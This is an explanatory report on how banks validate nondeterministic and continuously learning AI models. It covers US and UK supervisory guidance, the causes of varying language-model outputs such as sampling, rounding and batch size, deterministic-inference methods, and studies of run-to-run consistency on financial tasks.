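# Validating stochastic and continuously learning AI models in finance, and telling drift from adversarial manipulation

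## What bank model validation assumes about a model

Banks use mathematical models to decide whom to lend to, which payments to stop, what a derivative contract is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. One faulty model can cause thousands of bad decisions before anyone notices, so people who did not build the model check that it has a sound design, works as intended and is fit for its use. This is called model validation. Validators developed their methods mostly on models that stay the same after approval, but many AI systems give different outputs for the same input or keep learning from new data while the bank uses them. When the results of such a system change, the bank has to work out whether the cause is chance, a change in the model, a change in the world or deliberate deception.

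### What validators do

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. A formula that estimates the probability of fraud from a card payment's amount, merchant and hour of the day may well be a model, but a rule that blocks every payment above $5,000 is not.

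Bank validators check models such as credit scorecards. A scorecard is a formula that the bank fits to its past loans. It takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability, say 2.8%, that the applicant will default within a year.

Validators begin with conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense. They read the developer's documents and question the data, the assumptions and the tests. For example, a scorecard built only on loans from years of low unemployment has no data on how borrowers repay in a recession. The agencies accept that theory is not always the best guide to soundness, and write that for some models it may be more practical to measure which inputs drive the results or to compare the model with others. This matters for machine learning, where the developer often has no economic theory to derive the formula from.

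Validators also replicate results by rebuilding the scorecard from its documentation and data, entering the same applicant and checking whether they too get 2.8%. A different figure points to an error in the code, the data or the documentation. The agencies do not list replication as a separate part of validation, but in practice validators use it to check whether a model was built as described.

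Outcomes analysis compares what the model predicted with what happened. Suppose the scorecard gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3% probability of default, so the bank expected 300 defaults, but it counted 390 a year later. If borrowers defaulted independently, the count would have a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the gap of 90 would be more than five times that. But defaults are correlated because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so a careful validator allows for a wider spread before concluding that the scorecard is wrong.

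After launch, ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected given changes in products, clients, data or market conditions, according to the Federal Reserve text. The agencies name conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring as the three components. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's note, describes these as the traditional components, kept from the earlier guidance. Validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but the agencies then expect the bank to consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

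### Four assumptions

Critics argue that this practice suits AI badly. In American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion column, the charge is that the US guidance of 2011, which shaped validation for fifteen years, was written for more static, rule-based models. The charge is easier to test once it is split into the things that validators take for granted:

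1. The same input gives the same output.
2. The model that validators tested is the model in use.
3. There is a right answer, and the bank learns it in time to compare.
4. The people whom the model scores do not change their behaviour because of it.

Replication assumes that the same input always gives the same output, as it does when the scorecard returns 2.8% on every run. A language model, which writes text by randomly choosing each next piece according to its probability, might read an applicant's bank statements and report a monthly income of $4,100 on one run and $4,600 on the next. A validator whose figure differs from the developer's cannot immediately tell whether the difference comes from a mistake or from the model's randomness.

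Approval is meaningful only if the approved model is the one that makes the decisions. A scorecard can stay unchanged for a year between reviews. But if a bank updates a model's parameters every night and validation takes six weeks, the model in use will be 42 updates ahead of the one the validators tested by the time they sign their report. An outside supplier's model can change without the bank doing anything.

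Outcomes analysis requires a right answer to compare with the model's output. A bank waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted, and it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have. No later event shows whether a written summary of a customer's complaint was right, and several different summaries may be equally good. Banks had trouble with missing outcomes before AI. Those that lend to governments and very large companies see so few defaults that they can hardly test their estimates, and the agencies already let the form of outcomes analysis depend on what data a bank has.

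People may also change their behavior to get around a control. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay under that amount, which is itself a federal crime. The threshold is a rule, not a model, but any score that affects whether a person can get money creates the same temptation. Fraud models have faced people who try to evade them from the start.

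Each assumption also fails for some conventional models, so the claim that AI breaks validation is too strong as stated. But when one check failed on a conventional model, validators could usually rely on another. They could replicate the model exactly if outcomes came late, or wait for outcomes if replication was difficult. An AI agent that settles customer disputes may leave them far fewer checks to rely on, because its answers vary, its supplier updates it, nobody can say for certain what the right settlement was, and customers learn which phrases produce a refund.

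### A random model that validates well

Banks have used stochastic models for decades, and validators can handle them. The standard example is Monte Carlo pricing, which values a contract by simulating many possible futures and averaging the results.

For example, the program might price a call option that gives its holder the right to buy a share for $100 in one year. The share costs $100 now, the interest rate is 5% and the share's volatility (the yearly standard deviation of its returns) is 20%. The program draws a random number and turns it into a possible share price one year ahead. It calculates what the option would pay at that price, which is the excess over $100, or nothing if the price is below $100, and discounts the payment to today's money. It then repeats these steps with new random numbers. Each repetition is called a path, and the model's price is the average discounted payment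 over all paths.

That price is random, but its error follows a known law:

standard error = s / √N

Here N is the number of paths and s is the standard deviation of the discounted payment across paths, about $14.72 for this option. The standard error is about 15 cents with 10,000 paths and about 1.5 cents with a million. Halving the error takes four times as many paths.

For an option this simple, the Black–Scholes formula gives the exact price under the same assumptions, $10.45, so the validator can check the simulation against it. If a programmer had mistakenly entered a volatility of 25%, the simulated average would settle near $12.34. With 10,000 paths, the standard error would be under 20 cents, far too small to explain the $1.89 gap. The contracts for which banks need simulation seldom have such a formula, but a validator can test the program on simple options before moving to harder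 ones.

Replication also works, once the validator knows how close two results must be to count as agreement. Two independent runs of 10,000 paths will differ by more than about 41 cents only one time in twenty. If the developer reported $10.55, a validator's result of $10.30 is close enough, but $11.50 means something is wrong.

The validator can even remove the randomness. A computer normally generates its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting number, called the seed. A validator with a record of the seed, the code and the inputs can replay the run, which means repeating the same inputs on the same version of the system, and get the same price to the cent.

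Validators can therefore manage without identical outputs if they can repeat the random draw or know how widely results should scatter around a meaningful average. Monte Carlo pricing meets both conditions, but they are harder to meet with a language model. Setting a seed does not always reproduce the same text, because of the way computers round and group their calculations. A bank also usually acts on a single answer from a language model, whereas in Monte Carlo pricing it uses the average of 10,000 paths. If a model that reviews fraud alerts answers "escalate" in 70% of runs on the same alert, a thousand more runs will measure that rate more precisely but will not show whether escalating was right.

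### Four causes of a changed result

Suppose a fraud system flags 200 of 10,000 payments one week and 260 of 10,000 the next. The bank should expect some difference because the two weeks contain different payments. But if the payments are independent and the underlying rate has not changed, a gap of 60 or more would occur in only about one pair of weeks in 200. The bank has reason to look for a cause, and there are four to consider.

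Output variability means that an unchanged system gives different outputs for the same input. Some research papers call this "output drift", which is easy to confuse with drift in the data. If the fraud system uses a language model to read payment messages, a second run over the first week's payments might produce a different number of flags, such as 215 or 190.

Another is version change, a change to the system itself, which may be to its weights (the numbers a model learned in training), its prompt (its written instructions), its tools, the documents it looks up or the software that runs it. Perhaps the supplier installed a new release on Sunday night.

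Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the true outcome. Drift is natural if nobody caused it in order to influence the model. For example, customers may start paying foreign hotels when the school holidays begin.

The remaining possibility is adversarial manipulation, or an attack for short, in which somebody deliberately changes inputs, labels or other data to alter the model's results. For example, a fraud ring may be sending hundreds of small payments to learn which ones the system lets through.

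A bank that has kept the first week's payments and model version can narrow down why the model's outputs have changed. Running the old payments through the old version several times measures how much its outputs vary. Running the same payments through the current version shows the effect of the version change. Neither test separates natural drift from an attack, because drift and attacks both come in with the new data. A customer on holiday and a thief testing a stolen card can make the same payment to the same hotel, and the payment record doesn't include the purpose.

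Drift, attacks and version changes are harder to tell apart in a continuously learning model, one whose parameters the bank updates from new data while the model is in use. This week's holiday payments or fraud affect next week's parameters. Drift or an attack then also creates a new version of the model, and the bank can find that version without knowing what caused the change.

### What US supervisors ask for

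The guidance that critics usually have in mind no longer applies. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011 as SR 11-7 and OCC Bulletin 2011-12, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the guidance whose definition of a model appears above, numbered SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinds a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models and the OCC's handbook on model risk.

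The new text is less demanding than the old one. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They write that failure to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism, but they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists a narrower definition of "model" among the main changes.

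In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". (Generative AI produces text, images or other content; agentic AI acts autonomously towards a goal.) They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. The same footnote keeps all other AI models within the guidance. A fraud model that relearns its parameters every night is therefore covered as long as it neither generates content nor acts as an agent, while a language model that reads bank statements is not. Where the language model passes an income figure to a scorecard, the guidance seems to cover only part of the lending decision. The agencies define neither term in the document, so banks have to decide borderline cases themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions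 unanswered*, another opinion column, makes a similar complaint, mainly about agents.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance helps more with natural drift than with other causes of a changed result, such as model updates and deliberate manipulation. The agencies let the timing of validation depend on how often and how much a model changes, which allows for frequent updates, but they do not say how to validate them. Their list of what monitoring should take into account describes natural drift fairly well but omits deliberate manipulation.

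The OCC closed part of the gap for the excluded systems on 4 November 2026, when it issued Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, introduces a framework that examiners can use to review how banks use the technology. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. It covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The OCC (2026) says that the principles of Bulletin 2026-13 apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new document is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". The framework groups sixteen components under six headings,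 including model risk management, testing and performance monitoring. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do, so a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal notes.

Lawyers differ on how strongly the OCC's framework questions validation at a single date. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports, in the law firm's own paraphrase, that the OCC recognises "traditional point-in-time validation may be insufficient" where outputs are nondeterministic (they can vary on the same input) or where model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications change behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* gives much the same account and adds that the OCC encourages tests for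 changing behaviour, adversarial inputs and different responses to similar prompts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder account, in which some principles of model risk management may be instructive and a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to a system's rate of change, its non-determinism and its reliance on continuously updated models. On this milder reading, the OCC allows banks to adjust validation but does not find that validation at a single date fails.

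The framework is not binding. Mayer Brown points out that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The practical guidance is also general. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, banks may consider a system's expected variability when setting monitoring thresholds, which assumes that someone has measured that variability.

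More guidance may follow. In April the agencies said they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a public call for comment, on model risk, particularly banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In May Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described guidance as forthcoming. Steptoe's account of the regulatory background, dated 16 November 2026, lists the April guidance and a September framework from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, but no request for information. The agencies had probably not issued it by then, though an omission from a law firm's summary is weak evidence.

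### The United Kingdom

British supervisors make no exception for generative or agentic AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. The statement applies to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own internal models, and one of its five principles is independent validation. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition covers only quantitative estimates. A bank that uses one language model to sort complaints in both countries could therefore have to treat it differently in each. In London, the bank would check whether the system meets the definition of a model and, if so, validate it under the same principles as a scorecard. In New York, the system would fall outside SR 26-2,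 so the bank would have to design the controls itself, using the OCC's framework as a guide to what an examiner might ask.

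## Why an unchanged language model can give different answers

Some of the variation in a language model's answers is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from how computers round numbers and how servers share their work among customers. A bank can switch off the random choice with one setting. Removing the remaining variation requires control of the servers, and a bank usually doesn't have that if it rents its model from a supplier.

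### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum is over every token in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the user sets. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability.

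Suppose a model that reviews fraud alerts has three possible next tokens, "escalate", "close" and "ask", with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | "escalate" | "close" | "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0 |

The formula would divide by zero at a temperature of exactly zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that this differs from the formula's limit only when tokens tie for the highest score. If two tokens tie, the formula's probability for each approaches one half as the temperature approaches zero, but greedy software picks one by a fixed rule, typically the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

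At temperatures above zero, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At a temperature of 1, a draw below 0.665 gives "escalate", a draw from 0.665 to 0.910 gives "close", and anything higher gives "ask". The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, so reusing the seed can repeat them, as in Monte Carlo pricing. A draw of 0.70 will give "close" again as long as the boundaries between the tokens have not moved.

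The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes its next scores from the longer text. One different token can therefore change everything that follows. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support agent, an instruction to look up the customer's order differs by a few tokens from an instruction to pass the case to a human.

### Rounding

A language model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, when it doesn't choose words at random. This is partly because computers round numbers.

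A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, then 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Because of rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), a property called non-associativity. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example from ordinary computer arithmetic. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

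A token's score results from very many such additions. Many models also run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps seven bits for the fractional part of a number. Between 8 and 16 it has 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values, so neighbouring values are 8/128 = 0.0625 apart. Near 10, the computer can store 9.9375, 10 or 10.0625, but nothing in between.

If the exact scores of "escalate" and "close" are 10.02 and 10.01, both become 10 in BF16. The tokens tie, and greedy software picks whichever comes first in its vocabulary. The ranking can also reverse. Scores of 10.035 and 10.025 lie on either side of the rounding midpoint, 10.03125, so they become 10.0625 and 10, and "escalate" wins. If a different order of addition lowers the first score by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, "close" wins.

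*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of this. In one run, a model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, with the same question and the same preceding text, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The answers diverged from that word on.

### Other customers' requests

For rounding to make answers vary, something must change the order of addition between runs, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most language models run on, and got the same result to the last bit every time.

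Thinking Machines Lab attributes the different answers to batch size. Another common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give in roughly this form, is that a GPU has many cores working in parallel and adds their results in whatever order they finish. The company rejects this explanation for language models because the routines that generate text normally combine results in a set order.

A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together because a GPU works more efficiently that way. When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums alone and every core stays busy. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and adds their partial results at the end. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. A bank's request may share a batch with two others at 3 a.m. and with fifty at noon, so the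 amount of other customers' traffic can affect the bank's answer, although the text of their requests does not. Most of the fast routines for language models are not batch-invariant, which means that their result for a given request can change with the size of the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 texts were identical.

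That last result is good evidence for the batch explanation, because the variation disappeared when the company changed the routines. The figure of 80 is weaker evidence of how much answers vary in general. It comes from one prompt and one model, and a shorter answer would have had fewer chances to diverge. The count also treats any difference in wording as a different text, even when the facts don't conflict. At the first split, for example, both versions were true, because Queens is in New York City.

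A single changed token can alter most of the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an eight-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again on a server handling six requests a second, with every answer fixed at 512 tokens. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end, but most pairs that diverged had almost no matching stretch afterward. Longer answers are therefore more likely to diverge, including those in which a model writes pages of reasoning before giving a verdict.

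### How much precision matters

Yuan and colleagues measured how these small errors affect test results. They gave mathematics and programming problems to four open models of seven or eight billion parameters, two of which write out long chains of reasoning. They ran each model with greedy decoding under twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They did this in each of three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16 bits, but with ten for the fraction) and FP32 (32 bits, with 23 for the fraction).

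Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the BF16 figure amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points.

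Yet on MATH500, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged somewhere in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. The overall score hardly changed, so a validator who looks only at average accuracy could miss the divergence, while one who compares texts word for word could be alarmed by differences that don't affect the result. It is more useful for a bank to count how many individual decisions change, because a customer's application can get a different answer even when the average is stable. MATH500 consists of mathematics problems, so experiments on financial tasks are a better guide to how often decisions change.

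### Experts, hardware, documents and tools

Many large models are mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The model calculates which experts to use without randomness, but Hydari and Iqbal note that on a live server this choice can interact with the make-up of the batch and the way the server balances load between experts. A token sent to a different expert can get noticeably different scores.

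Hardware can also change a model's answers. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on one type of GPU than on the other. When several GPUs share a model, each computes part of a sum, and they then add the parts together. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result with four GPUs, but not with two, since a + b equals b + a even in rounded arithmetic. A bank that replays an old decision on newer chips may get a different answer even with the same model and request.

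Variation can also arise before the model runs. Many bank systems search a store of documents and paste the results into the prompt. If two policy documents are equally relevant, the search software may return them in either order, which changes the prompt. This counts as output variability of the whole system because the customer's question was the same, whereas an edit to one of the documents counts as a version change.

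An agent also calls tools such as an account lookup or a fraud database. If a lookup times out, the agent may take different steps than it would if the lookup had succeeded. If the customer's balance has changed since the first run, the agent is working from different data, so a different answer is not a sign of randomness. Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend testing repeatability with everything outside the model, including search results and tool responses, either frozen or recorded and played back.

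### Removing the variation, and what it costs

Higher precision makes ties and swaps rarer. Near 10, neighbouring values are about a millionth apart in FP32, compared with 0.0625 in BF16. But Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16. They propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it. Neither method guarantees identical answers, because the order of addition can still change.

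Batch-invariant routines add numbers in the same order whether the batch holds one request or a hundred. They lose some speed because they cannot adapt to the load. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from a small model on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, a first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42 seconds.

The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, built on this work to add a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that answers took 34% longer on average in this mode with two of the three sets of attention routines tested. In a 50-trial test that ran one prompt in batches of varying size, normal mode produced three or four distinct outputs and deterministic mode produced one. At the time, deterministic mode did not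 support mixture-of-experts models and needed further work for models spread over more than two GPUs.

Gond and colleagues measured the same mode independently and found that it cut the number of tokens produced per second by 24% to 36%. This is close to what LMSYS found, because a job that takes 34% longer produces about 26% fewer tokens per second. They also found a much larger drop, from 931 tokens per second to 415, when one of the eleven requests a server was handling needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower routines.

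Their own method, LLM-42, confines most of the cost to the requests that need it. It works by decoding, verifying and rolling back:

1. The server processes the prompt in a fixed way, which makes the first token of the answer repeatable.
2. It generates the next tokens with the ordinary fast routines, in whatever batch happens to be running.
3. It then recomputes those tokens in a block of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition, so this check gives the same result on every run.
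4. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens, along with one more that the check has produced. If they differ at some point, it keeps the tokens before that point, takes the check's own token there, discards the rest and carries on.

For example, if the fast routines propose "close the alert" and the check gives "close this", the server keeps "close", takes "this" and generates the rest again. Every check yields at least one new token, so generation always advances. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results for those tokens with the ones from the check, since small errors could otherwise carry over into later tokens.

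When one request in eleven had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, about 2% below normal. When every request had to be repeatable, it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. A bank could then require repeatable answers for credit decisions but not for marketing drafts. However, the speed figures come from one eight-billion-parameter model, and the software is a prototype. Each check also briefly delays every request on the server, including those that don't need to be repeatable.

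### Whether to force identical answers

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that forcing a language model to give identical answers is the wrong goal. They say that a model represents a spread of possible answers, and that allowing only one answer per prompt hides what testers most need to see. They report that models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt can fail often when the wording changes, and that dangerous answers may appear only when testers sample many times.

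Repeated sampling is more likely to reveal rare failures than testing at temperature zero. Suppose a model gives a customer illegal advice in 2% of sampled answers. A tester who runs it once at temperature zero will probably see an acceptable answer, and will see the same one on every repeat. Sampling 150 answers gives the tester a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰).

The researchers prefer what they call distributional reproducibility, where the mix of answers stays the same even if individual answers differ, and semantic stability, where the wording may change but the meaning stays the same. These are sensible goals for many bank tasks, since summaries of a complaint don't all need to use the same words. But they concede that bit-for-bit repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing (checking that an update has broken nothing) and some scientific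 audits.

Auditing differs from testing because a bank facing a disputed refusal has to account for the particular answer it gave, not just the distribution of answers the model might have given. The bank can find that answer in its log and use replay to confirm that the recorded system produces it from the recorded input. Replay also lets an auditor change one thing at a time. If changing only the customer's postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the postcode made the difference. A single pair of runs could not establish this if the answer might have changed anyway. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that nobody can audit a huge model by reading it, so an auditor has to check that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. The paper is about how developers build models, but the same reasoning applies to the answers models give.

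The two needs conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a server can sample and still be repeatable. Joshi and colleagues' definition of bit-for-bit determinism rules out sampling, but SGLang's deterministic mode allows it. SGLang adds a random amount, computed from a seed, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Any one seed gives the same answer every time, and over many seeds the tokens come up with their softmax probabilities. A tester can run 200 seeds to see the spread of answers, and an auditor can later replay any one of them. The objection is a good reason not to test a model on one seed or only at temperature zero, but a weak one against batch-invariant routines, whose main drawback is that they run more slowly.

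### What seeds and temperature zero guarantee

A seed fixes only the random draws. In the fraud example at a temperature of 1, the probability of "escalate" is 0.665, so a draw of 0.664 gives "escalate". If a different batch size shifts that probability to 0.663, the same seed and the same draw give "close".

Shifts like this are common enough to matter. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs of four models, on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and in batches of 2 to 16. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, by similar amounts in all four models, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The paper suggests that a tester may be able to use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how prone an answer is to change. For a bank that can see those probabilities, this would take much less computation than running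 every case a hundred times.

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but rounding can still swap two tokens with nearly equal scores, and search results, tools and supplier updates can still change the answer. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI lets users set a seed but describes the results only as "mostly consistent", and returns a fingerprint of its system so that users can notice when something behind the service has changed. If the fingerprint differs between two runs, a bank should suspect a version change before attributing different answers to chance.

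A validator who looks only at the answers also can't tell how close the decision was, even if the answers are perfectly repeatable. On a batch-invariant server at temperature zero, a model that assigns a 51% probability to "escalate" and 49% to "close" will answer "escalate" every time, as will a model that assigns 99% to "escalate".

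## How much repeated runs differ in financial tasks

Researchers who repeat financial tasks with language models report anything from complete agreement between runs to almost none, largely because of differences in what they compare. Two credit memos can recommend the same loan even if every sentence differs, and an agent can approve the same loan twice after checking different things.

### Four kinds of consistency

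Suppose a bank uses an agent to review personal loans, and the bank's policy is to refuse any loan that would raise the applicant's debt payments above 40% of monthly income. One applicant's payslip shows an income of $4,500 a month. Her debt payments, including those on the new loan, would be $1,700, or 38% of her income. On the first run, the agent reads the payslip, looks up her debts at a credit bureau, calculates the ratio and writes, "Approve. Payments of $1,700 are 38% of income." The bank then runs the same application four more times and compares each result with the first.

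| Run | What the agent does | Same text? | Same facts? | Same decision? | Same route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Takes the same steps and words the approval differently | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Reads the bank statement instead of the payslip, counts a monthly $300 transfer from savings as income, gets 35% and approves | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Takes the same steps, gets 38% and refuses because the ratio is close to the limit | No | Yes | No | Yes |
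| 5 | Skips the credit bureau, copies the debts from the application form and writes the same words as on run 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rewording in run 2 is harmless. Run 3 reaches the right decision from the wrong income. The same mistake would approve an applicant with payments of $1,850, which is 41% of the correct income of $4,500 but only 39% of the mistaken $4,800. Run 4 gives the customer a different answer. Anyone who compares only the outputs would find no fault with run 5, but the agent relied on debts that nobody had verified.

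An example from outside finance shows that repeated runs can agree on facts and still reach different decisions. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes sending Claude Opus 5.5 an identical request five times in one day, asking whether a study of a glucose meter met a testing requirement. Two runs cited the same document but relied on different studies in it and reached opposite conclusions. The other three answered that this could not be determined.

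The kind of consistency a bank needs depends on the task. When a model summarizes a complaint repeatedly, it's usually enough for the summaries to contain the same facts. Repeated runs of a credit decision need to reach the same decision based on the same facts, since US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. If an agent can freeze accounts or send payments, it also matters whether it takes the same steps each time, because some steps have consequences of their own.

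### Identical text in sixteen runs

An experiment from November 2025 used the strictest test of output, identical text. The researchers gave five models three kinds of task: questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, short client summaries, and requests for a database query in the language SQL. They ran each model 16 times on each task at temperatures of 0 and 0.2, which makes 480 runs. These are the shares of identical outputs at temperature zero:

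| Model | Questions on reports | Client summaries | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With 16 runs, 12.5% means two runs, and the 95% confidence interval goes from 3.5% to 36%. For the perfect scores, the interval starts at 80.6%. The experiment could easily have missed a model that changed its output one time in ten, because such a model would still give 16 identical outputs about 19% of the time. A bank that processes thousands of applications would notice the changes quickly.

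Consistency varied widely by task. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen's answers about the annual reports were identical in only 56.3% of runs, while its summaries and SQL were identical in every run. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, also found that consistency depends on the task. They ran three OpenAI models 50 times on five kinds of finance and accounting work, such as classification, summarisation and prediction, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs.

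Comparing exact text also counts harmless differences. "$5.3 billion" and "5.3 billion dollars" do not match, and two SQL queries that return the same total do not match if they label a column differently. The November 2025 researchers also used a looser test, which accepted figures within 5% of each other, but their headline percentages are for identical text. A 5% tolerance can be too generous. In the loan example, overstating the income by 5% is enough to move an applicant from 41% to 39%.

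### Whether larger models are less consistent

The researchers concluded that consistency falls as models get larger, and they recommended models of seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work. Their data fit that pattern, but five models are too few to establish it, and the models differed in more than size. Qwen ran on local software and the other four on IBM's cloud service. Unlike the two small models, GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture of experts, with 128 experts in each block according to OpenAI, so batching may affect it more.

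The researchers also suggested that the variation comes from the architecture of very large models. The Thinking Machines Lab experiment is strong evidence against this, because Qwen3-235B, which has nearly twice as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B, stopped varying its answers once the company changed the server's routines.

Small models can be inconsistent too. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports low consistency on multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single letter, so differences in wording can't explain the result. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) found that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each labeled financial text much the same way in two runs, while two runs of the smaller open model MPT differed significantly. No model's two runs were identical. Changing the prompt reduced agreement for every model, and did so more than changing the temperature.

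*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports that, in tests of financial agents, four small open models running on local software repeated their decisions at rates of 98% to 100%, compared with 89% to 94% for four commercial models from Google and Anthropic. However, the Anthropic models ran at the supplier's default temperature because the requests did not specify one, and the local models used a different serving system. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of model size from the effects of temperature and serving.

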